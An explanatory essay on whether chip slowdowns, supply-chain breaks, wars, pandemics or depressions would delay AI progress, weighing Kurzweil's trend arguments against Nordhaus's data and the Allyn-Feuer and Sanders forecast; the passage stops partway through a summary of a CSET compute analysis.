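# Would a hardware slowdown or a global shock such as a pandemic slow AI progress?

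## What AI progress depends on and how it could be interrupted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2010, and over the same period developers have trained them with more and more computing power, or compute. Compute depends on specialised chips, the factories that make them, the buildings that house them and the power stations that supply them with electricity. All of these are expensive, and several come from only a handful of firms. Anyone forecasting AI therefore has to judge how much events outside the field could matter. Chips might improve more slowly than they used to, or there might be a macro shock, meaning a sudden disruption of the wider economy such as a pandemic, a war or a financial crisis.

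Some forecasters think AI progress is largely insulated from hardware slowdowns and global shocks, because the economic incentive to continue is so strong that money and effort will overcome most obstacles. Others think progress depends on a supply of compute that physical limits, a broken supply chain or a collapse in investment could slow, perhaps for years. Much of the dispute is about how long each kind of disruption would delay progress and whether the industry would make up the lost time.

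### The inputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, and adds the people who combine them. A model learns from data. Algorithms are the procedures that turn the data into a working model, including the model's architecture and training method, and compute carries out those procedures.

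An outside event would affect these inputs differently. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. Hardware is tangible, and a few companies dominate several steps of its production. An earthquake in Taiwan could stop chip deliveries without affecting any published algorithm. Researchers fall somewhere in between, since illness or a loss of funding can interrupt their work without erasing what they know.

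The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects much of the public data on the subject, calls a model a frontier model if it ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release. People also use the term more loosely for the most capable current models.

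Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, which means it has doubled every five months or so. The growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 roughly matches this trend. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. That is a 67-fold increase in 34 months, or one doubling every five to six months.

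A developer can raise training compute by using more chips at once, running them for longer, or buying better ones. All three have contributed since 2018, and the number of chips has contributed most, according to Epoch AI's measurements. Only buying better chips depends on progress in chip technology, and people often confuse two measures of that progress.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of about 41% a year. It doesn't cover price. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. It improves with more transistors, better chip designs and less precise arithmetic (halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput), and it falls when sellers raise their margins.

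Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, charged $5,700 for its 2016 flagship and $34,000 for its 2022 flagship, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI also calculated performance per dollar for the whole market by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. It rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Most of the increase came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips; before then, performance per dollar was nearly flat.

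Better methods can substitute for hardware. If a new training method needs only a third of the compute to match the old result, its compute-equivalent gain is three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this gain over time. A common estimate is that the gain triples each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

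Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth at more than tenfold a year for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

The contribution of hardware is much better measured than that of methods. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year for the improvement in methods, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that much of it may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Some methods also bring larger gains at larger scale. In one comparison the essay cites, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older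 design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern is general, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is a by-product of growing compute, and a chip shortage that slowed the growth of compute would slow that progress too.

### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for all of them except Huawei, which export controls have cut off. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

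The processor needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American company Micron took 18%, according to Jie (2026) in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. Korean production is concentrated in so few places that the investment bank Bernstein estimates both Korean companies' HBM sales from the export statistics of three provinces, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

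The memory then goes to TSMC, which joins it to the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since added capacity, and the shortage is now in memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that it will last through 2027. Processors have been easier to get. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so in a shortage they could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. They already buy nearly all HBM, so they could gain little more of it by outbidding other buyers.

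Finished chips go into data centres, mostly in the United States, where Epoch AI's *AI chips* places 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so a financial crisis could also slow AI progress.

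Each link has its own lead time, the time between deciding to add compute and having it in use. TSMC fabricates a processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. Data centres take longer. Epoch AI finds that the largest take about two years from the start of construction, which it dates from satellite images and permits, to the first evidence that the site can draw a gigawatt. Power can take longer still. Quartz (2026) reported average waits of 128 weeks for large transformers, up to seven years for gas turbines, and five to ten years to plan, permit and energise new transmission lines.

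These lags would delay the effects of a disruption. If TSMC's plants stopped tomorrow, chips already past fabrication would keep shipping for up to about four months. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, sites nearing completion could still open, and the gap in capacity might not appear for a year or two. The lags would also slow recovery, since a developer that cancels a site cannot get it back within a month of funding returning.

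### Three kinds of disruption

Suppose a capability milestone, such as an AI that can do a particular job unaided, requires 625 times today's training compute. If training compute grows fivefold each year, the milestone arrives in four years. Suppose also that something disrupts this growth at the end of the first year.

One possibility is a lasting fall in the growth rate of compute. If chips improve more slowly or budgets stop rising as fast, so that compute triples each year instead of growing fivefold, the milestone arrives about 17 months later. This kind of disruption is serious because the delay is longer for more distant milestones. A milestone originally eight years away is delayed by more than three years, and one twenty years away by almost nine.

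In another scenario, compute stops growing for a year (existing chips keep running, but nobody adds to them), then grows about elevenfold a year until it is back on its old path at the end of the fourth year. The milestone arrives on time, but anything due during the halt or shortly after it comes late. A forecaster who looked only at year two would therefore see an eight-month delay and might well take it for a permanent one.

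The time lost to a halt may also never be made up. If compute stops growing for a year and then resumes its earlier fivefold growth, everything after that comes a year late, whether it was due in year two or year twenty.

| Milestone originally due | Growth falls for good, from 5× to 3× a year | One-year halt, made up by year 4 | One-year halt, never made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 2 | 6 months late | 8 months late | 12 months late |
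| End of year 4 | 17 months late | on time | 12 months late |
| End of year 8 | 39 months late | on time | 12 months late |

Of the three, the lasting slowdown has the mildest effect at first but by far the worst a few years later. Early evidence after a shock could therefore be misleading. A dramatic stop in chip deliveries might have no remaining effect by the end of the decade, while a gradual slowdown that nobody reports as a crisis could delay progress by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives an example in which slower compute growth delays the arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

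The arithmetic leaves out algorithmic progress. If the milestone depends on effective compute, and methods keep improving threefold a year during the one-year hardware halt, the halt delays the milestone by about seven months instead of twelve. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if better methods depend on growing compute, the delay would be closer to the full year.

Real disruptions will also combine different effects. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories could first cause a halt, then a lower growth rate if the replacement factories were worse or more expensive. A financial crisis might instead cause a few years of low spending followed by a rapid increase.

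A delay is material if it pushes back a capability milestone by a year or more. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but at recent rates training compute grows fivefold in a year, which is a large increase to lose. Shorter delays should still be reported, in months, but they don't settle the argument in favour of those who expect outside events to hold AI back. A shock derails a milestone if it pushes it past a stated deadline that it would otherwise have met. Derailment therefore depends on how much time the milestone had to spare, so a three-month delay can derail a forecast for the end of 2030, while a two-year delay can leave a forecast for 2040 intact.

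## The view that economic incentives keep AI progress on course

The best-known arguments that outside events hardly affect technology predate today's AI industry and concern computing in general. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argues that computing power has grown exponentially for over a century, through two world wars and the Great Depression. His main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to modern chips. On the chart's logarithmic vertical scale, growth at a constant percentage rate would appear as a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curve upwards. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he calls this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate also rises.

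In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil puts the doubling time at three years early in the twentieth century, two years at mid-century and one year by 2005. He treats recessions as a fairly weak cycle on top of the underlying growth. After each one, including the Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the recession.

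Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, made a bolder claim about the same chart during the 2009 recession. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), he said there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy", and that neither the Depression nor either world war had made a meaningful difference. On his website, steve.blog, he calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic conditions don't determine it. He accepts that the fortunes of individual computer companies can rise and fall sharply.

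Kurzweil also offers a reason for the resilience. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he says that progress in each computing technology follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as engineers exhaust the technology's potential. As the limits become apparent, the pressure to find a replacement grows. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, they turned to transistors. Mollick (2006) discusses another possible mechanism. Chip companies base their production goals on Moore's law, so the forecast helps make itself come true. A company that lost a year to a recession would still have the old target to aim for.

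The mathematical model in Kurzweil's appendix is less favourable to his conclusion than the chart. It has three quantities: V, the computing power that a unit of money buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, the resources people spend on computation. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to both computing power and resources:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

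Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂NW, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge, and of computing power with it, is proportional to N. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially. Suppose a depression halves N for two years, after which spending returns to its old path. Computing power grows at half its usual rate for those two years and loses about a year of progress, and nothing in Kurzweil's own equations makes up that loss when spending recovers. The lag shrinks as growth speeds up (if N doubles over the following decade, a one-year lag becomes a six-month lag), but it never disappears.

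### The argument applied to AI

The version of the argument that people apply to AI relies more on incentives than on a chart. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments expect very large returns from more capable AI, much larger than the cost of the chips, power and researchers it requires.
2. Many firms and several states compete for those returns, so if one drops out, others carry on.
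3. When an input runs short, the competitors pay more for it, replace it with something else or engineer their way around it.
4. They do this quickly compared with the time remaining before the milestone in question.

Therefore, outside events will not delay AI milestones by much.

This argument is reasonable, and parts of it clearly describe how the industry behaves. For instance, AI companies can outbid most other buyers for scarce processors, and better training methods can make up for some missing hardware. But the argument could fail at any of its four steps.

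Developers have to pay for data centres long before the expected returns arrive. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence, they can stop funding developers even when the potential returns are as large as ever. There is some evidence that this happens outside AI. ITIF (2020) reports a study by Bryan Hardy and Can Sever in which patenting fell 9.3% more in industries that depend heavily on outside finance than in other industries in the four years after a banking crisis.

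Competition among AI developers helps protect progress if one of them fails, but it helps much less if a supplier they all share fails. If TSMC's factories in Taiwan closed, having a dozen rival developers instead of two would not produce any more chips.

Paying more has limits too. A higher price moves existing supply to the buyers who value it most, but total supply grows only once someone has built more capacity. If the obstacle is physical, such as a transistor that engineers can't make any smaller, there may be nothing to buy at any price until someone has a new idea.

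Most of the disagreement is about speed. A critic can accept that investment will continue and that engineers will eventually replace whatever is missing, and still expect a long delay. If the replacement takes five years to build, anything that depends on it could be five years late.

It helps to separate two versions of the insulation claim. The strong version holds that shocks have no effect on the path of progress. The weak version holds that shocks cause short delays, which the industry then makes up. Jurvetson's "absolutely no coupling" is the strong version, while Kurzweil's "snaps back" is closer to the weak one, since an economy has to fall before it can snap back. (On his website Jurvetson speaks of the long-term trajectory, which would be compatible with either.)

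*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, gives a clear counterexample that refutes the strong version of this view as a general rule about information technology. The cost of a gigabyte of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while, then stayed comparatively flat. Demand for storage was strong throughout, and computing companies that had planned on ever-cheaper drives struggled to keep their own prices down.

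The weak version is harder to test because doing so requires year-by-year data to show how long a delay lasted and whether progress later returned to its old path.

### The dispute over the smooth curve

Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the data behind such curves were much messier than people believed. He thought Moore's law had never accurately described the chip industry, and had survived because people kept changing its meaning and choosing data to suit it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, said that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he forecast a slower pace from about 1980, with the most complex chips doubling their component count every two years. By the 1990s people were using his name for a third claim, that computing power at a fixed price doubles every 18 months.

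Tuomi also went through the arithmetic in Moore's 1975 paper. Larger chips and finer features could explain about a 640-fold increase in components since 1959, but Moore's original forecast was about 65,000 components. Moore's latest data point was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore calculated as if the chip had 64,000 components, then attributed the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit design.

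Kurzweil's chart covers a much longer period than Moore's law. His list of sources, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes online chronologies, computer magazines, a few histories and a dataset by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curves he wanted, and complained in the Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* that these exponential histories blended quite different phenomena.

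Kurzweil replied to Lanier that adding more machines only makes the trend clearer, and asked whether anyone could name a calculating device from around 1901 that offered better value than one from 2001. He replied similarly to Tuomi, in a response that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote. In 1967 he had used a computer at MIT that cost several million dollars and executed 250,000 instructions per second, and he had recently bought one for $2,000 that executed a billion per second. Kurzweil said that if Tuomi were right, neither machine could have existed.

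But Tuomi had never denied that computers had improved enormously, or claimed that they had improved linearly. Muehlhauser and Rieber think Tuomi used the word "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it very loosely. They seem to be right, and the difference matters here because Kurzweil's two computers show only how far the technology came in about 35 years, not whether it stalled for three years somewhere in between.

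Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, looked at six long series covering storage, bandwidth and the speed of computation. As their title indicates, they favour faster-than-exponential growth, which gives some support to Kurzweil's upward bend. But a long series can bend upwards either because growth accelerates steadily or because it is slow for decades and then suddenly speeds up. Only steady acceleration would fit the claim that the process carried on regardless of the Depression and the war.

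### Computing from 1930 to 1945

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus assembled price and performance data for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006. He found an abrupt change in how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell, and the table gives his estimates for each period. The rates are logarithmic, so 69% a year means the cost halves every year.

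| Period | Fall in the cost of computing, % a year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 years |

The estimated rate of progress before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other measures in the study show a little more progress, around 3% a year, close to the growth of the whole economy at the time. Nordhaus estimates that computing capability improved by perhaps a factor of ten from skilled clerks to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s.

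This is very different from Kurzweil's curve. Kurzweil fits his data with the formula

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. By this formula, the computing power that $1,000 could buy increased more than 4,000-fold between 1900 and 1939. Nordhaus's median cost for 1900–1939 is about a fifth of the cost of calculating by hand. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Kurzweil plots the best machine of its day and Nordhaus takes the median of the machines in each period. Early data are also poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only twelve of them, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Even so, the gap is far too large for an error of that size to explain.

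If Nordhaus is right, the Depression is a weak test of whether progress in computing is insulated from shocks, because there was hardly any rapid growth for it to interrupt. With so few reliable machines, a pause of several years in the 1930s could easily go unnoticed, so these data can't show whether the Depression delayed computing.

Calculating machines continued to spread during the First World War. Manufacturers produced about 120,000 of them from 1901 to 1910 and 780,000 from 1911 to 1920. Computing advanced rapidly during the Second World War. In Nordhaus's statistical test, the most likely break in the trend is 1944, though the test can't reliably distinguish that year from the years around it. Computing moved from mechanical calculators to electronic machines in this period, and military users wanted computers for tasks such as breaking codes and calculating the paths of shells.

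Jurvetson is right that the war did not hold computing back. But computing in that period is a poor example of technology advancing independently of outside events, because rapid progress began at about the time when governments at war badly needed calculations. A war can also slow progress if it destroys the factories that make the machines, but American computer research in the 1940s did not depend on a supplier in a combat zone.

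The decades after 1945 are better evidence that progress in computing is insulated from economic shocks. Computing costs fell quickly in every period, through several recessions, and Nordhaus describes the improvement as virtually continuous. Coyle and Hampton report in *Progress of computing* (2023) that costs kept falling fast until the mid-2010s, which suggests that the 2008 financial crisis made little difference. But these shocks were milder than a depression or a world war. Covid-19 is a more recent test with much better data.

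### Invention in the Depression

Records of invention are more detailed than records of early computers. US patent applications fell by roughly 40% during the Depression, so the economy clearly affected invention. But invention continued on a large scale, and some kinds of inventor suffered much more than others.

At the time, most patents came from independent inventors working outside established firms. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?*, their patents plunged in the 1930s and never recovered, while firms' patents fell much less. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) examined the cause by comparing changes in patenting between areas that the Depression hit hard and areas that it hit less hard. Independent patenting fell further in the hard-hit areas and stayed lower, mainly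 because inventors lost access to finance. Young and inexperienced inventors suffered most, but large firms innovated more, and their investment in research staff and laboratories rose during the decade.

The drop in patents also overstates the loss of useful invention. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the same research, found no observable change in how often later patents cited the affected inventors' work. The lost patents seem to have been mostly minor. Some of the independent inventors moved into firms, where over the long run they produced patents with greater impact. Around Cleveland, Ohio, inventors who had been active in the 1920s kept patenting at about the same rate as earlier generations.

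This is probably the best historical support for the weak version of insulation. A severe shock damaged the country's largest source of invention, and other institutions took on part of the work. The comparison is encouraging for large technology companies that can pay for AI research out of their own profits. It is less encouraging for AI developers that rely on investors, because their position is closer to that of the independent inventors.

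It is also much cheaper to keep an inventor at work than to keep AI computing power growing fivefold a year. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945, according to Nordhaus, and 2.3% in 2000. An industry that small needs fairly little money to get through a slump. Tuomi argued in 2002 that chips had improved under unusual economic conditions, with supply exceeding what users needed, and that past trends would become a worse guide as chips grew more important to the economy. Computing was resilient partly because it was small, and AI companies, which now spend close to $1 trillion a year on equipment and buildings, may not be as resilient.

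### What a long trend can hide

Even if the smooth curve were accurate, it would not show that shocks cause only negligible delays, because a chart covering a century is too coarse to reveal a delay of a few years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a four-year delay leaves buyers with a quarter of the power they would otherwise have had. By Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar rose by more than fourteen orders of magnitude over the twentieth century. On a chart of that range, a factor of four takes up about 4% of the height, which is easy to mistake for ordinary scatter.

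Yet four years is a long time in AI forecasting. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) consider whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They estimate a roughly 10% chance of a severe depression over a twenty-year period, and a 50% chance that such a depression would delay the milestone past 2043. Someone could accept both estimates and still believe Kurzweil's curve, because a depression that moved the milestone from 2042 to 2045 would make it miss the deadline but would barely change the curve.

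Nordhaus's data contain a delay of about this size. If the cost of computing had kept falling from 1975 to 1985 as fast as it fell in the previous decade, computing in 1985 would have cost less than a quarter of what it did. A machine due to reach a given price in 1985 would have reached it about two years late. Costs then fell so quickly that they were back on the earlier path by about 1989. The weak version predicts this kind of recovery, but it came some fourteen years after the slowdown began, and Nordhaus could not establish what caused the slowdown or exactly when it happened. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that in an earlier version of his data, performance grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940, but by under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980.

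Kurzweil's forecast illustrates the same problem. His formula implied that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the actual figure was two orders of magnitude lower, even in Kurzweil's own data. His formula predicted that lower level for about 2017, so price-performance was some six years behind schedule. If it improves by 49% a year, as the performance per dollar of AI chips did from 2023 to 2025, it will need over eleven more years to reach the level he expected for 2023.

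## The view that hardware limits and shocks could delay AI by years

People who expect long delays usually accept that companies badly want better AI and will pay for it. But they doubt that money can buy chips and factories quickly, and they think a shock is fairly likely to disrupt progress over a couple of decades. The fullest statement of this view is a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders on whether AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI and had written his doctorate on possible successors to the silicon transistor.

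They name ten conditions for the milestone, estimate the chance of each if the earlier ones hold, and multiply the estimates. Five concern technology and manufacturing. Someone has to invent the right algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). AI must cost less than $25 an hour to run (16%), robots must become cheap and capable (60%), and industry must make enough chips and electricity (46%). The product of these five is about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding interruptions from regulation (70%), a slowdown that AI itself causes, for instance by warning of danger (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%). The product of all ten is 0.4%.

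Shocks are only a small part of why that total is so low. Removing all risk of war, pandemic and depression would raise it only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Readers who find the 0.4% absurd can therefore still take the estimates for shocks seriously, and those estimates are quite high.

### Why money may not restore progress quickly

Kurzweil expects engineers to switch to a new technology when the old one reaches its limits. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the switch would take too long to help before 2043. They counted the years from first prototype to mass production for six major improvements to the silicon transistor, none of which replaced it. The quickest took about 12 years. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took about 25, and a new insulating material, hafnium oxide, took about 40.

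Replacing the silicon transistor would be harder. They give a 20% chance that by about 2035 someone invents a mass-producible device that beats it on both cost and energy use. They give a 5% chance that such a device is more than ten times better, the minimum they think would make the industry switch quickly, and a 30% chance that manufacturers could then scale it up in time. Multiplied together, these give a 0.3% chance that all three happen. Sales of each generation of silicon chips also funded the next. Few people will buy a new kind of chip that is worse than silicon, so investors would have to fund all of its development until it caught up.

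If this is right, engineers will be limited to the improvements still possible with silicon. The paper forecasts that computing speed per dollar will improve 10- to 100-fold over about 15 years, or 17% to 36% a year. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so nearly all of that growth would have to keep coming from bigger budgets.

Their other example is the car industry. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in 2020 and then couldn't get enough chips when sales recovered. In 2021 alone, the shortage reduced their production by about 11 million vehicles and their revenue by about $210 billion. Cars use only about a tenth of the world's semiconductors, and they don't need the most advanced ones, so chipmakers could have earned a lot from a fairly modest increase in production. Supply still took about three years to catch up, because manufacturers first had to build the tools and the factories.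 AI companies are better placed to get scarce chips than carmakers were, but only while there are other buyers to outbid.

### The odds of a war, pandemic or depression

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates imply about a 40% chance that at least one of the three shocks derails AI by 2043, because the chances of avoiding each one (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95) multiply to about 0.60.

| Shock | Chance that it derails the milestone by 2043 | Chance that it derails the milestone by 2100 |
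|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 10% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 5% |
| Severe depression | 5% | 2% |
| At least one of these | 40% | 16% |

The odds of a shock making AI miss a 2100 deadline are lower, even though there is much more time for something to go wrong, because development could stop for decades and still finish in time. The 40% therefore depends partly on when the authors expect AI to arrive, and isn't the chance that a shock delays AI by any particular number of years. If AI does reach the milestone by 2043, they expect it to do so near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would make it miss the deadline.

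War accounts for most of the risk. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push the milestone past the deadline at 75%. Their main worry is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that stops TSMC's factories. The 40% includes an increase they made because a government that saw a rival close to cheap, human-level AI might attack before it was too late.

Proponents of this view use the 1918 influenza as their comparison for a future pandemic. By their figures, it killed about 1% of humanity, roughly ten times the toll of Covid-19 up to 2023. They cite *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), expect extreme epidemics to become more common, and put the risk of a pandemic as bad as 1918 at about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one over twenty years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

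Such a pandemic could delay AI in five ways. It could cause a recession or depression, discourage companies from building chip factories, and disrupt supply chains through lockdowns, closed borders and absent workers. It could also kill important researchers and make the others less productive.

Even so, they think AI would probably meet the deadline. They put the chance that a natural pandemic would derail progress at 5%, which implies that only about one in four pandemics on the scale of 1918 would do so. In the other cases, vaccines might arrive quickly, the delay might be short, or AI might reach the milestone first. They add 5% for engineered pandemics, where better AI could help both the people making a pathogen and the people trying to stop it.

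These figures are rough, and the authors admit that it is hard to base them on quantitative analysis. Their table of forecasts also mistakenly gives a 66.8% chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 within twenty years, at a risk of 2% a year. That is the chance of avoiding one, and the chance of having one is 33%. The error doesn't affect their own estimate, which uses the 1918 comparison.

The depression estimate rests on even less evidence. Judging by patents, they count only one depression in about 200 years that slowed American technology. From that single case they estimate a 10% chance of a severe depression over twenty years, which they halve because some depressions would not make AI miss the deadline. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. They also suggest that the mild recession of 1969 may have set back interplanetary travel by decades, because it affected how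 Congress funded the successors to the Apollo programme. If so, a recession that barely affects the rest of the economy can badly delay a technology that depends on one source of money.

According to the paper, a shock can derail AI only if it comes well before the milestone, so readers who expect the milestone within five or ten years may want to reduce the odds of derailment substantially. The paper doesn't give a figure for this reduction. If the yearly risk is constant, a 40% risk over twenty years becomes 23% over ten years and 12% over five.

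### Richard Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in an online discussion with Sanders, among other objections, that the 62% chance of derailment implied by the paper's five interruptions is far too high. The paper gives AI about a 1% chance of meeting the five technical conditions by 2043. If AI does meet them, Ngo argued, it will probably do so just before the deadline, which leaves little time for anything to derail it.

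The authors could answer that a shock in 2025 also counts if AI would otherwise have met the conditions by 2043. But they often assume that advanced AI already exists and makes wars and engineered pandemics more likely, which could hardly apply to a shock in 2025.

Sanders confirmed that the estimate counts early shocks. He explained that its first part is the chance of success without derailments, and its second is the chance that an AI effort otherwise on track is derailed. He also expected expensive human-level AI to exist for quite some time before the milestone, so it could raise the risk of war in those years. His explanation makes the calculation coherent, but it doesn't justify applying the higher risk to the early years too.

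Ngo also pointed out that one of the technical conditions is a massive increase in chip production. If that had happened, Taiwan would probably matter far less than it does now. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on where the factories are today.

Their main disagreement was over events that speed AI up. Ngo uses the word "rerailed" for cases in which something as extreme as a derailment puts AI on track for a deadline that it would otherwise have missed. He gives three examples: an international race like the space race, an expensive but superhuman AI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours investment into AI. Suppose each has a 5% chance of putting AI back on track. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The chance of reaching the milestone is then

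(0.01 × 0.38) + (0.99 × 0.14) ≈ 0.14

The first term is the original estimate, a 1% chance of being on track multiplied by a 38% chance of avoiding all five interruptions. The second covers the 99% of cases in which AI was not on track, and adding it raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%.

Ngo accepted that this may be too generous. By the paper's numbers, AI that misses the deadline will often miss it by decades, so speeding it up enough to meet the deadline would be much harder than delaying it past the deadline. But even at 1% for each event, the total would be about 3%. Sanders replied that the paper had given no explicit probability to such events and that including them was "very reasonable".

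The 14% is no better founded than the 0.4%, since the three 5% figures are only illustrations. But the example shows that the effect of extreme events depends on how likely AI was to be on track without them. Suppose war, pandemic or depression has a 40% chance of derailing AI that is on track, and favourable shocks have a 14% chance of rescuing AI that isn't. The two effects then cancel out when the chance of being on track is about 26%. Someone who starts below that should expect extreme events, on balance, to improve AI's chances. Someone who starts at 50% should lower the estimate to about 37%.

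The Second World War was a shock that helped computing. But destroying a chip factory is probably easier than causing a scientific breakthrough, so harmful and helpful shocks don't deserve equal weight by default.

### An earlier forecast that compute growth would slow

Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar case based on hardware limits alone, without assuming a war or pandemic, in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OpenAI researchers had reported in 2018 that the compute used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser argued that cost, chip supply and engineering would each make this growth impossible to sustain.

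The simplest argument was that training would become too expensive. At Google's cloud prices, and with chips running at full speed, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million to train. If the compute used to train the largest models kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because halving the price would offset only one doubling, or 3.4 months of growth. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027.

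They then estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, which they thought was, if anything, too high. If the old trend continued, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. If the supply were ten times larger than they estimated, this would happen only a year later.

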